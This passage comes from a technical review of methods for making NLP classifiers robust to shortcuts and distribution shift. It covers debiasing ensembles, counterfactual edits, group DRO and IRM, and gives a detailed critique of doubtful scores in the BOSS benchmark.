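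Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, repeated the HANS experiment and proposed an alternative called confidence regularization. A plainly fine-tuned "teacher" model first produces label probabilities for each training example. The method flattens these probabilities in proportion to how well the shortcut model does on the example, and then trains a new model to reproduce them. If $\hat t_k$ is the teacher's probability for label $k$ and $\beta$ is the shortcut model's probability for the correct label, the new target is

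$$\frac{\hat t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j \hat t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

With teacher probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and a $\beta$ of 0.8, the targets become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The new model still learns the right answer from easy examples, but with less confidence.

Both groups used BERT-base. The MNLI scores are for the matched genres, on the development set for Clark and colleagues and on the test set for Utama and colleagues.

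| Experiment | Training method | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Plain fine-tuning | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| | Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| | Learned trust in the shortcut | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| | Learned trust with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |
| | Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Utama and colleagues | Plain fine-tuning | 61.1 | 84.6 |
| | Product of experts | 69.2 | 83.0 |
| | Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 84.7 |

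The product of experts raised scores on HANS by 5.5 points in one experiment and 8.1 in the other, but lowered scores on MNLI by between 1 and 2 points. Utama and colleagues traced most of that loss to the main model having learned little from examples the shortcut model could already solve. Confidence regularization raised HANS scores by as much without the loss on MNLI.

These gains are large for this field, but some of them did not come from the ensemble. Reweighting, which multiplies each example's ordinary loss by one minus the shortcut model's probability for the correct label, beat every ensemble that Clark and colleagues tried with BERT. Scores also varied a lot between runs. When Utama and colleagues trained a model on the teacher's unaltered probabilities, with no information about the shortcut, HANS accuracy still rose to 64.4%, a gain about 40% as large as the one from confidence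 regularization.

The trade-off was much worse in paraphrase detection. Utama and colleagues trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested on PAWS, where pairs share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. The product of experts raised accuracy on the non-duplicate PAWS pairs from 9.8% to 49.9%, but accuracy fell from 96.9% to 71.0% on the PAWS duplicates and from 88.4% to 80.8% on the Quora duplicates. Word overlap alone solves nearly 80% of the Quora training examples, so the product of experts, which gives those examples less weight, has little left to learn from. Confidence regularization lowered accuracy on the PAWS duplicates less, to 91.0%, but raised it to only 19.8% on the non-duplicates.

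Results also depend on how closely the weak model's shortcut matches the one the test targets. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), which describes a similar method, the weak model that helped most on HANS was built by hand to capture word overlap. One that saw only the hypothesis helped less because it could not detect overlap with the premise.

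Clark and colleagues found the same in question answering. They tested on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a distracting sentence that resembles the question to each passage. The learned-trust ensemble with its penalty raised the score of an older model without BERT-style pretraining from 42.5 to 48.3 on the harder version of the test. The score measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. They then made the weak model ignore pronouns and numbers, because the distracting sentences never repeat those words from the question, and the score rose to 51.8. On ordinary SQuAD, this second version's score fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

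*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes the need to describe the shortcut. Its weak model is an ordinary learner of limited ability that relied heavily on word overlap, though no one designed it to. Using it in a product of experts significantly improved results on the HANS pairs without entailment, again with a small loss on MNLI. This only works if the weak model learns the shortcuts that will fail later and leaves the useful features to the main model. Yuan and colleagues found no significant benefit from a debiasing ensemble on the broader range of shifts in BOSS.

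### Editing examples so that the label changes

Another way to use human knowledge is to have people show which parts of a text determine its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to change examples just enough to make a different label correct. Unlike EDA's edits, which are supposed to preserve the label, these are supposed to change it. A worker might turn "a gripping plot, beautifully filmed in Norway" into "a dull plot, badly filmed in Norway". "Norway" now occurs once with each label, so it no longer predicts either.

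The workers revised 1,707 film reviews for the training set. For NLI, they edited either the premise or the hypothesis of pairs from SNLI, a dataset whose premises are image captions, and produced 6,664 new training pairs. Revising a review took about five minutes, and revising an NLI sentence took about four. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision and $10,778 in total.

A recurrent network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original test reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. Training on both kinds raised these scores to 81.7% and 92.0%. In NLI, the edits also removed a well-known shortcut. A model given only the hypothesis can classify about 69% of SNLI pairs correctly, but after training on the combined data it did little better than chance. These results show that the model had become less dependent on certain cues. But workers had edited the revised test examples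 in the same way as the training examples, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform on text from another source.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 8,300 examples from the edited dataset, including 1,700 unedited SNLI pairs, and compared it with the same model trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On MNLI, which covers a wider range of genres, training on the edited dataset worked better than training on the 1,700 unedited pairs alone, but only as well as training on the 8,300 ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, so there is no obvious reason to pay for edits instead of new examples.

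The edited data were less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. They also made the model worse on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase leaves the correct label unchanged but triggers the negation shortcut.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why edits can backfire. Suppose a training set contains 100 entailment pairs in which both sentences mention two children who are eating. Workers turn each hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The numbers match in all 200 original and edited pairs, half of which are entailments and half contradictions. Matching numbers therefore seem useless for predicting the label, just as "Norway" did in the film review, and the model learns to rely only on the verb. It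 will then fail when the hypothesis is "three children are eating".

Joshi and He make this precise with a linear model in which the text has robust features, whose relation to the label is stable, and unstable features, whose relation may change. If workers edit all the robust features, training recovers the ideal classifier. If they edit only some, the unedited features lose their correlation with the label and get no weight. The mean of each feature flips sign between the two labels, and Joshi and He scale these means so that the robust and unstable parts each have squared length 1. In this model, augmentation does more harm than good whenever the edited features account for less than about 0.77 of the robust part.

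To check this, they sorted the SNLI edits into types, trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on edits of several types. They trained the baseline on the same number of unedited SNLI pairs.

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed quantifiers | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
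| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type but often reduced it on others. For example, training on insertions raised the score on insertions by 4.4 points and lowered the score on negation by 14. Training on phrase replacements did better on the other types, presumably because the category includes many kinds of change. Results were more favourable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested.

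Accuracy on MNLI also rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit without increasing the number of examples. But the edited data's advantage over ordinary SNLI data disappeared once the training set had more than about 2,000 examples, and it depended on the pretrained model. With BERT, the edited data raised MNLI accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs. With the stronger RoBERTa, it lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%.

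The edits strengthened two of the shortcuts they should have weakened. Workers often made a contradiction by inserting "not", so negation became a better predictor of contradiction. High word overlap also became a better predictor of entailment. On MNLI pairs with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with edited data.

### Edits written by a language model

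A language model can write edits more cheaply than crowd workers and perhaps with more variety. *DISCO* (2022) used GPT-3 to produce edited NLI pairs and reported that adding them to part of SNLI improved accuracy on most of its robustness tests. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) generated whole training sets with weaker shortcuts. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 13.3 points, but by only 2.9 with RoBERTa-large.

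Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, combine generated edits with a different loss. Their method makes two variants of each training text:

- The "positive" variant keeps the label. A program finds out which parts of speech the classifier can lose without becoming much less accurate, typically function words such as "the" and "for". It then hides some of these words and picks new ones in each pass through the data.
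- The "negative" variant reverses the label. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, changes as few of the important words as it can.

Training pulls the model's internal representation of the original text towards the positive variant and pushes it away from the negative one. For a text $x$ with variants $x^+$ and $x^-$, the loss is essentially

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(x,y) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(x,x^+) - d(x,x^-) + m\big)$$

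where $d$ is the distance between two representations and $m$ is a margin. If $m$ is 1 and the positive variant lies at a distance of 0.5, the second term is zero only when the negative variant is at least 1.5 away. A model that represents a text mainly by its function words breaks this rule, because the negative variant shares most of them with the original.

Bae and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on small original datasets, with about 1,700 examples for sentiment, 2,100 for detecting sexism and 1,700 for NLI. These are the accuracies on OOD data:

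| Task and test set | Plain fine-tuning | EDA | Human edits | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Yelp reviews | 94.9 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 film sentences | 79.4 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Sentiment, food reviews | 95.2 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment, tweets | 73.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Sexism, a second dataset | 81.0 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| NLI, hard MNLI pairs, matched genres | 73.3 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
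| NLI, hard MNLI pairs, mismatched genres | 74.0 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 74.9 |

SALAD beats plain fine-tuning in every row. Its average gain is 6.5 points for sentiment, 2.4 for sexism and 0.9 for NLI. The sentiment gain comes almost entirely from SST-2 and tweets, where plain fine-tuning was weak. EDA gets nearly three quarters of that gain without a language model.

The small training sets probably inflate the improvement on SST-2. When Bae and colleagues trained on larger standard review datasets, plain fine-tuning on IMDb reached 89.2% on SST-2, about 10 points more than with the 1,707 reviews. Across six pairs of training and test datasets, SALAD raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 91.6%. Bae and colleagues also chose the weight $\lambda$ separately for each dataset to get the best performance, which may favour SALAD slightly.

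The headline averages look better than the results in the table because they include a test on human-edited examples from the original datasets. For NLI, SALAD gained 11 points on that test, which accounts for about four fifths of its overall improvement. For sexism detection, accuracy on the edited examples rose from 49.2% to 88.5%.

For NLI, the loss seems to matter more than the edits. When Bae and colleagues only added the generated edits to the training data, average accuracy on the two sets of hard MNLI pairs was 68.8%, compared with 73.6% for plain fine-tuning. The full method reached 74.5%. This fits Joshi and He's finding that edits can teach a model to ignore useful features, and suggests that a suitable loss can prevent most of the damage.

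### Group labels and domain labels

A developer may not know how to write a counterfactual but may have labels that divide the training data into groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses the common definition of a group as one combination of a misleading attribute and a correct label. With negation as the attribute and three NLI labels, there are six groups, such as entailment pairs with a negation word. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

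$$\min_{g}\; P\big(f_\theta(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, trains for the corresponding loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) developed it for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

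Each group has a weight $q_g$. After each batch, the program multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high losses thus get more influence on the next update.

In the earlier example of 100 negated NLI pairs with ten exceptions, plain fine-tuning leads a model with no other information to give contradiction a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then 0.11 on the contradictions and 3.0 on each of the other two groups. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, so the model instead gives each label a probability of one third, and all three losses are 1.10. Unlike focal loss, group DRO therefore removes the reliance on negation completely in this example.

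Large networks complicate this because they can memorize the training data. Once a model fits every training example almost perfectly, including the ten exceptions, every group's training loss is close to zero and group DRO has nothing to correct. The poor accuracy on small groups appears only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with ordinary training settings was hardly better than plain fine-tuning on the worst group. It worked when they stopped training early or penalized large weights much more strongly than usual, because the model could not memorize the exceptions and the training losses still showed which groups it handled poorly. With early stopping, BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI rose from about 66% to 78%, and its average accuracy fell by one or two points.

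Domain labels, such as product categories or MNLI's genres, support a different approach. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Let $\Phi$ be the network and $R^e$ its average loss in domain $e$. The practical version of IRM multiplies the network's output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalizes any domain in which changing $w$ would reduce the loss:

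$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Suppose the word "cheap" goes with positive reviews 90% of the time for kitchen goods and 70% of the time for electronics, and the two domains are equally large. A classifier trained on both gives "cheap" a positive probability of 0.8. This is too low for kitchen goods and too high for electronics, so the gradient is −0.14 in the first domain and +0.14 in the second, and each domain adds a penalty of about 0.019 before multiplication by $\lambda$. A word that goes with positive reviews 80% of the time in both domains adds no penalty. With a large $\lambda$, training will favour words that predict the label equally well in both domains.

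IRM can therefore find a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength varies between the training domains. This is a serious limitation for NLI. McCoy and colleagues suspect that examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut are rare in all of MNLI's genres, because every genre was crowdsourced in the same way. If so, IRM could not find the shortcut by using the genres as training domains.

### What group labels achieve on real text

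WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, includes two text tasks that show how much results depend on the match between the labels and the test. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. Comments that mention certain identities are toxic more often than average, so a classifier may flag harmless comments about those groups. The score is worst-group accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The other task is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review by a reviewer who does not appear in the training data. The score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across test reviewers, so a score of 54% means that accuracy is at least 54% for about nine in ten reviewers.

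| Training method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, average | Amazon, 10th-percentile reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.2 | 56.0 | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| IRM | 88.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 52.4 |

On CivilComments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points. On Amazon, neither method beat plain fine-tuning on either measure. The identities in the CivilComments test also occur in its training data, so the group labels identify the groups on which the model will be tested. The Amazon groups are the individual reviewers in the training data, and improving accuracy on the hardest of them may not improve it on reviewers who appear only in the test data.

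Much of the gain on CivilComments may come from balancing the classes. Toxic comments are a small minority, and plain fine-tuning misses many of them. When Koh and colleagues gave toxic and non-toxic comments equal total weight, without using identity labels, worst-group accuracy was 69.2%.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) compared group DRO with plain training on balanced data, obtained either by sampling every group equally often or by discarding examples until all groups were as small as the smallest. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was about 61% with plain fine-tuning, 72% with either kind of group balancing and 70% with group DRO. On MNLI, though, balancing reached at most 70%, compared with 68% for plain fine-tuning and 78% for group DRO. Balancing is easier to run and a sensible first choice, but it does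 not always match group DRO.

CivilComments is still a standard test in recent work. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses it alongside three image datasets and separates methods by whether they need group labels for training, validation or both. A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings.

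Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can define groups differently. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes an experiment that merges the eight identities into a single attribute, leaving four groups, for a fair comparison with a leading version of group DRO. Merging can hide low accuracy on comments about one identity. For example, if a classifier is right on 60% of 100 toxic comments about one religion and on 80% of 900 toxic comments about the other identities, its accuracy on the merged group is 78%.

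Group labels also have to mark the right shortcut, and the training data must contain exceptions to it. *Invariance Pair Guidance* considers the extreme case in which some groups are missing from the training data. Reweighting cannot help with these groups because they have no examples to weight.

*UNMASK* (2026) searched for shortcuts in CivilComments without using the identity labels. It found ten that both BERT and RoBERTa classifiers used in every training run. Six involved words for the identities that WILDS labels, and a seventh, on social issues such as racism and sexism, was closely related. The other three, including the use of interjections, had no counterpart in the labels, so balancing the data by identity would not directly correct them.

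## The BOSS experiment: five methods against plain fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues compared five robustness methods with plain fine-tuning on the 15 OOD test sets in BOSS. The best method, FreeLB, raised the average score by less than one point, and the others lowered it. The benchmark remains well known, and Kumar and Mishra called it a notable effort in their 2025 survey. Several scores in the comparison are doubtful, and at least one is arithmetically impossible. The finding that no method helps much still holds if these scores are excluded, but most of the evidence on EDA and the debiasing ensemble is lost.

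### The tasks and test sets

BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training set and three OOD test sets. One task is named entity recognition, in which the model finds and classifies names in a text, for example by tagging "Oslo" as a location.

| Task | Training set | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon product reviews | DynaSent (deliberately hard sentences), SemEval (tweets), SST (film-review sentences) |
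| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments (online comments) | AdvCivil (altered comments), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (machine-written statements) |
| NLI | MNLI (ten genres of English) | ANLI (adversarial pairs), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (pairs by a language model and crowd workers) |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal texts), WNUT (social media) |
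| Question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdvQA (adversarial questions), NewsQA (CNN news), SearchQA (quiz questions with search results) |

For each task, Yuan and colleagues chose a large and varied training set. They then looked for test sets that came from different sources, contained dissimilar texts, and on which a plainly fine-tuned model did much worse than on data like its training set.

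BOSS includes AdvCivil, WANLI and AdvQA as exceptions to its similarity rule. Each derives from the training set of its task. On a scale where identical datasets score 100, their similarity to that training set is 95, 85 and 96, compared with 52 for NewsQA and only 4 for ContractNLI. The 15 shifts therefore range from a complete change of subject to small, targeted changes in familiar text. For example, the attack used to create AdvCivil added typos and distracting sentences, and three people checked that the labels still fitted.

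BOSS required a large drop in performance, which ruled out the easier tests. It excluded a set of posts from a white supremacist forum because the model still classified over 80% of them correctly. It also excluded SQuAD Shifts, which applies SQuAD's question-writing procedure to passages from several sources, because the model still scored 89. The results therefore apply to hard shifts and don't show whether a method helps or hurts on mild ones.

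### The choice of methods

Yuan and colleagues picked what they considered the most representative methods from the categories in a 2022 survey by Wang, Wang and Yang. EDA and FreeLB represent methods that alter the training data, and label smoothing and focal loss represent changes to the model or its training. A debiasing ensemble, of the kind Clark and colleagues developed, represents methods that build in prior knowledge, in this case knowledge of a shortcut. Yuan and colleagues left out the survey's fourth category, causal intervention, because researchers typically use such methods when training data are scarce.

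The experiment mainly tests general-purpose methods. The five do not include counterfactual edits, group DRO, IRM or any other domain-generalization algorithm, although the Amazon product categories and the MNLI genres could have served as training domains. The results are therefore not evidence against the methods with the largest gains on known groups.

### The scores

The pretrained model was DeBERTa for named entity recognition and T5 for the other tasks. The scores below, from the June 2023 preprint, are accuracies for the first three tasks and answer-overlap scores for question answering. EDA and the ensemble have no scores for the last two tasks because Yuan and colleagues considered both methods inapplicable to those tasks.

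| Task | OOD test set | Plain | EDA | FreeLB | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DynaSent | 47.38 | 46.39 | 47.94 | 46.20 | 47.31 | 41.83 |
| | SemEval | 49.90 | 48.02 | 47.88 | 50.11 | 46.35 | 54.98 |
| | SST | 75.16 | 75.82 | 76.66 | 76.76 | 76.19 | 63.36 |
| Toxicity | AdvCivil | 57.47 | 57.47 | 63.55 | 57.72 | 57.84 | 47.02 |
| | Implicit Hate | 63.77 | 63.77 | 62.22 | 62.29 | 62.66 | 61.05 |
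| | ToxiGen | 68.83 | 68.83 | 67.98 | 67.66 | 67.98 | 65.32 |
| NLI | ANLI | 36.19 | 34.50 | 36.13 | 36.53 | 36.50 | 35.16 |
| | ContractNLI | 37.06 | 46.25 | 40.94 | 39.26 | 39.36 | 17.79 |
| | WANLI | 63.32 | 46.40 | 63.58 | 63.32 | 62.86 | 17.79 |
| Named entities | CoNLL | 69.10 | – | 66.66 | 61.04 | 68.81 | – |
| | E-NER | 48.01 | – | 50.84 | 50.49 | 48.04 | – |
| | WNUT | 45.45 | – | 47.77 | 45.51 | 47.21 | – |
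| Questions | AdvQA | 51.19 | – | 51.07 | 50.64 | 50.93 | – |
| | NewsQA | 63.77 | – | 65.03 | 63.96 | 63.97 | – |
| | SearchQA | 37.47 | – | 39.57 | 36.03 | 34.51 | – |

These are the scores on ID data:

| ID test set | Plain | EDA | FreeLB | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90.94 | 91.66 | 91.39 | 91.02 | 90.19 | 50.72 |
| Civil Comments | 87.15 | 87.15 | 85.63 | 87.10 | 86.65 | 82.99 |
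| MNLI | 89.40 | 65.57 | 89.83 | 89.17 | 89.68 | 77.67 |
| Few-NERD | 79.89 | – | 80.08 | 79.30 | 79.66 | – |
| SQuAD | 93.14 | – | 93.51 | 92.97 | 93.32 | – |

Counting the OOD gains and averaging the changes from plain fine-tuning gives this summary:

| Method | OOD sets tested | OOD sets improved | Average OOD change | Average ID change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 15 | 9 | +0.92 | −0.02 |
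| Label smoothing | 15 | 7 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Focal loss | 15 | 8 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| EDA | 9 | 2 | −1.29 | −7.70 |
| Ensemble | 9 | 1 | −10.53 | −18.70 |

FreeLB is the only method with a positive average change, and much of that comes from AdvCivil, where it gained 6.08 points. Without AdvCivil, its average gain is 0.55 points. On sentiment analysis, with product reviews as training data, its average gain was almost zero because it gained 1.5 points on film-review sentences and 0.6 on DynaSent but lost 2.0 on tweets.

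Focal loss improved scores on more than half of the OOD sets, but four of its eight gains were smaller than 0.3 points. It also lost 8 points on CoNLL, which alone makes its average change negative. Label smoothing did best on ContractNLI and WNUT but lost about 3 points each on SemEval and SearchQA.

On ANLI, every method scored between 34.5% and 36.6%, while random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Scores this close to chance can hardly show which training method is better.

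### The two published conclusions

Yuan and colleagues concluded that plain fine-tuning "remains a strong baseline". The other methods beat it on some datasets, such as E-NER, WNUT and NewsQA, but their advantage is limited and they can hurt performance. FreeLB was the most effective, and the ensemble was the worst.

The second takeaway is that a method's effectiveness is "consistent, yet limited to specific datasets". Different methods tend to succeed or fail on the same datasets, but none does well on all the datasets of a task. The latter claim is only narrowly true. FreeLB beat plain fine-tuning on two of the three NLI datasets and fell short on ANLI by two of its 3,200 examples, while focal loss also beat fine-tuning on two and tied on WANLI.

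FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing all beat plain fine-tuning on six OOD sets and all did worse on another four, so they agreed on 10 of 15. This is weak evidence that some datasets particularly suit robustness methods, because all three comparisons use the same plain fine-tuning score. If that score happens to be low on some dataset, every method will seem to help there. If the four training procedures were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, plain fine-tuning would have the highest or lowest of the four scores about half the time, so the three methods would agree on seven or eight sets, only slightly fewer than the ten observed.

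### Doubtful scores for EDA and the ensemble

Some entries need correction or at least an explanation. Yuan and colleagues published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later in 2023. The revision may have changed individual scores, but they still conclude in the abstract that the five methods offer no significant improvement.

EDA's four toxicity scores are identical to those of plain fine-tuning. Two separately trained models would almost never match to two decimal places on all four datasets, one of which has 97,320 comments and another 21,480 tweets. The plain fine-tuning scores also appear in the results that Yuan and colleagues used to select the datasets, so the EDA row is probably a copy of the plain fine-tuning row. If so, the results don't show how EDA performs on toxicity.

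EDA lowered accuracy by 24 points on MNLI and 17 on WANLI. Its edits make some labels wrong, which probably explains part of these drops, but the drop on MNLI is so large that something may also have gone wrong in training.

The same damaged model appears to gain 9 points on ContractNLI. That test set has 2,091 pairs, so its score of 46.25% means 967 correct answers. Yuan and colleagues also tested two larger models, T0-3B and T5-3B, without fine-tuning them, and both scored 46.29%, or 968 correct answers. Two different models are unlikely to get exactly the same number right by analysing contracts. More probably, both gave every pair the same label, which was correct for 46.29% of them. T5-3B's scores on the other three NLI sets, which range from 33.5% to 37.2%, support this explanation, because a fixed answer would score about that if the three labels were roughly equally common.

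The preprint does not list how often each label occurs in ContractNLI. Yuan and colleagues write that the NLI datasets have no serious imbalance, so they did not balance them as they did most of the sentiment and toxicity data. But if one label does cover 46% of ContractNLI, always choosing that label would beat plain fine-tuning by 9 points. EDA's result would then mean only that its model gave nearly every pair the most common label. The smaller gains of FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing on this dataset could also come from choosing that label more often.

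The only usable OOD scores for EDA are therefore its sentiment scores and the two lower NLI scores. On sentiment, EDA raised accuracy on Amazon reviews by 0.7 points but lowered the OOD average by 0.7 points.

The ensemble's reported accuracy of 17.79 on WANLI is impossible. WANLI has 5,000 test pairs, so each correct answer adds 0.02 points and every accuracy must end in an even digit, as all the other WANLI scores in the table do. The ensemble also scores 17.79 on ContractNLI, which is possible there because it corresponds to 372 correct answers out of 2,091. Someone may have copied the ContractNLI score into the WANLI column by mistake. The ContractNLI score is itself only about half of what random guessing would achieve.

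Leaving out both scores reduces the ensemble's average loss on OOD data from 10.5 to 4.3 points. It still beats plain fine-tuning on only one of the remaining seven sets, the SemEval tweets, where it scored 54.98% against 49.90%. That gain is hard to attribute to robustness because the model scored only 50.72% on Amazon reviews, the kind it was trained on, so it did not learn its own task properly.

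In earlier experiments by Clark and colleagues and Utama and colleagues, debiasing ensembles using a product of experts lost less than 2 points on MNLI, while the BOSS ensemble lost 11.7. But both groups had a weak model that matched the shortcut in their test. Product reviews and tweets differ in many ways, and no single known shortcut explains the shift between them. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao and Chang (2022) criticize existing methods because they usually rely on one fixed weak model to handle various shortcuts, even though some shortcuts are easier to learn than others. The BOSS result is a warning against using an ensemble without a suitable weak model, but it is poor evidence about an ensemble designed for a shortcut that the developer has identified.

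### Two sets of toxicity scores for plain fine-tuning

The preprint gives two different sets of toxicity scores for plain fine-tuning. The second appears as a reference row in the comparison with large language models. Yuan and colleagues describe this row as the plain results from the methods table, and for the other four tasks it does match them exactly. For toxicity, the figures are different:

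| Test set | Plain, methods table | Plain, reference row | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (ID) | 87.15 | 88.63 | 85.63 |
| AdvCivil | 57.47 | 50.67 | 63.55 |
| Implicit Hate | 63.77 | 62.29 | 62.22 |
| ToxiGen | 68.83 | 65.74 | 67.98 |

The two plain fine-tuning scores on AdvCivil differ by 6.8 points, more than FreeLB's gain of 6.1. AdvCivil has only 823 comments, so these differences amount to 56 and 50 correct answers. If both plain scores come from genuine training runs, repeating plain fine-tuning can change the AdvCivil score by more than FreeLB's largest gain in the table.

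FreeLB's gain on AdvCivil also has a simpler explanation than better robustness. AdvCivil scores fall as Civil Comments scores rise, and FreeLB scores lower on Civil Comments than either plain run, so it should score higher on AdvCivil even if the method does not improve robustness. The larger T5-3B offers a rough check, since it scored 86.32% on Civil Comments and 60.75% on AdvCivil when Yuan and colleagues plainly fine-tuned it.

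| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, reference row | 88.63 | 50.67 |
| Plain, methods table | 87.15 | 57.47 |
| Plain, T5-3B | 86.32 | 60.75 |
| FreeLB | 85.63 | 63.55 |

Each point lost on Civil Comments goes with a gain of roughly 4 points on AdvCivil. A straight line through the first and third models predicts 63.8% for FreeLB, almost exactly what it achieved, so by this estimate its effective robustness on AdvCivil is about zero. Three plain models are too few for a reliable trend, but the estimate is a good reason not to count AdvCivil as a success for adversarial training.

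### Which pretrained model produced the scores

The preprint is also inconsistent about model size. According to its text, the methods experiment used the "base" versions of T5 and DeBERTa. But the plain fine-tuning scores are identical to those from the dataset-selection runs, which are captioned as using the much bigger "large" versions.

If the plain scores came from large models and the other scores from base models, the comparison would be seriously biased toward plain fine-tuning, but the ID results make that unlikely. On MNLI, Few-NERD and SQuAD, FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing all scored within 0.6 points of plain fine-tuning, and FreeLB scored slightly higher on all three. Smaller models would probably have fallen further behind. The methods can therefore still be compared, but it is unclear which model size the results describe.

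### The gains that remain

Only FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing have scores on all five tasks without an obvious copying error. The next table shows their average OOD changes, recalculated in three ways. The first replaces plain fine-tuning's toxicity scores with those from the reference row, the second leaves out toxicity, and the third leaves out toxicity and ContractNLI.

| Method | As published, 15 sets | Other plain toxicity scores, 15 sets | Without toxicity, 12 sets | Also without ContractNLI, 11 sets |
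|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | +0.92 | +1.67 | +0.84 | +0.56 |
| Label smoothing | −0.24 | +0.52 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Focal loss | −0.44 | +0.32 | −0.35 | −0.58 |

Label smoothing and focal loss average a gain or a loss depending on the toxicity baseline, so the data do not show that either method helps or hurts overall. FreeLB's average gain stays positive in every version, and it improves results on seven of the 11 least doubtful sets. It gains 2 to 3 points on E-NER, WNUT and SearchQA but loses more than 2 points on CoNLL and SemEval.

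The table gives one score per method and test set and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so an average gain of half a point could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, it is small compared with the drop in scores under distribution shift. Plain fine-tuning scores 41 points lower on tweets than on Amazon reviews, and FreeLB does not narrow that gap.

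## The case that the pretrained model and the data matter more than the method

FreeLB, the best of the five methods in BOSS, raised the average OOD score by less than one point. On GLUE-X, switching between two plainly fine-tuned pretrained models of about the same size raised the average OOD score by more than four points.

Researchers who put the model and the data first argue that EDA, FreeLB and focal loss reuse the developer's labelled examples and add little outside information. A better pretrained model contains knowledge from billions of words of other text, and a better training set includes cases that the old one lacked. If "mid" never appears as an insult in the pretraining text or the product reviews, reweighting the reviews will not teach a classifier to handle the tweet "that film was so mid".

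### Nineteen pretrained models on GLUE-X

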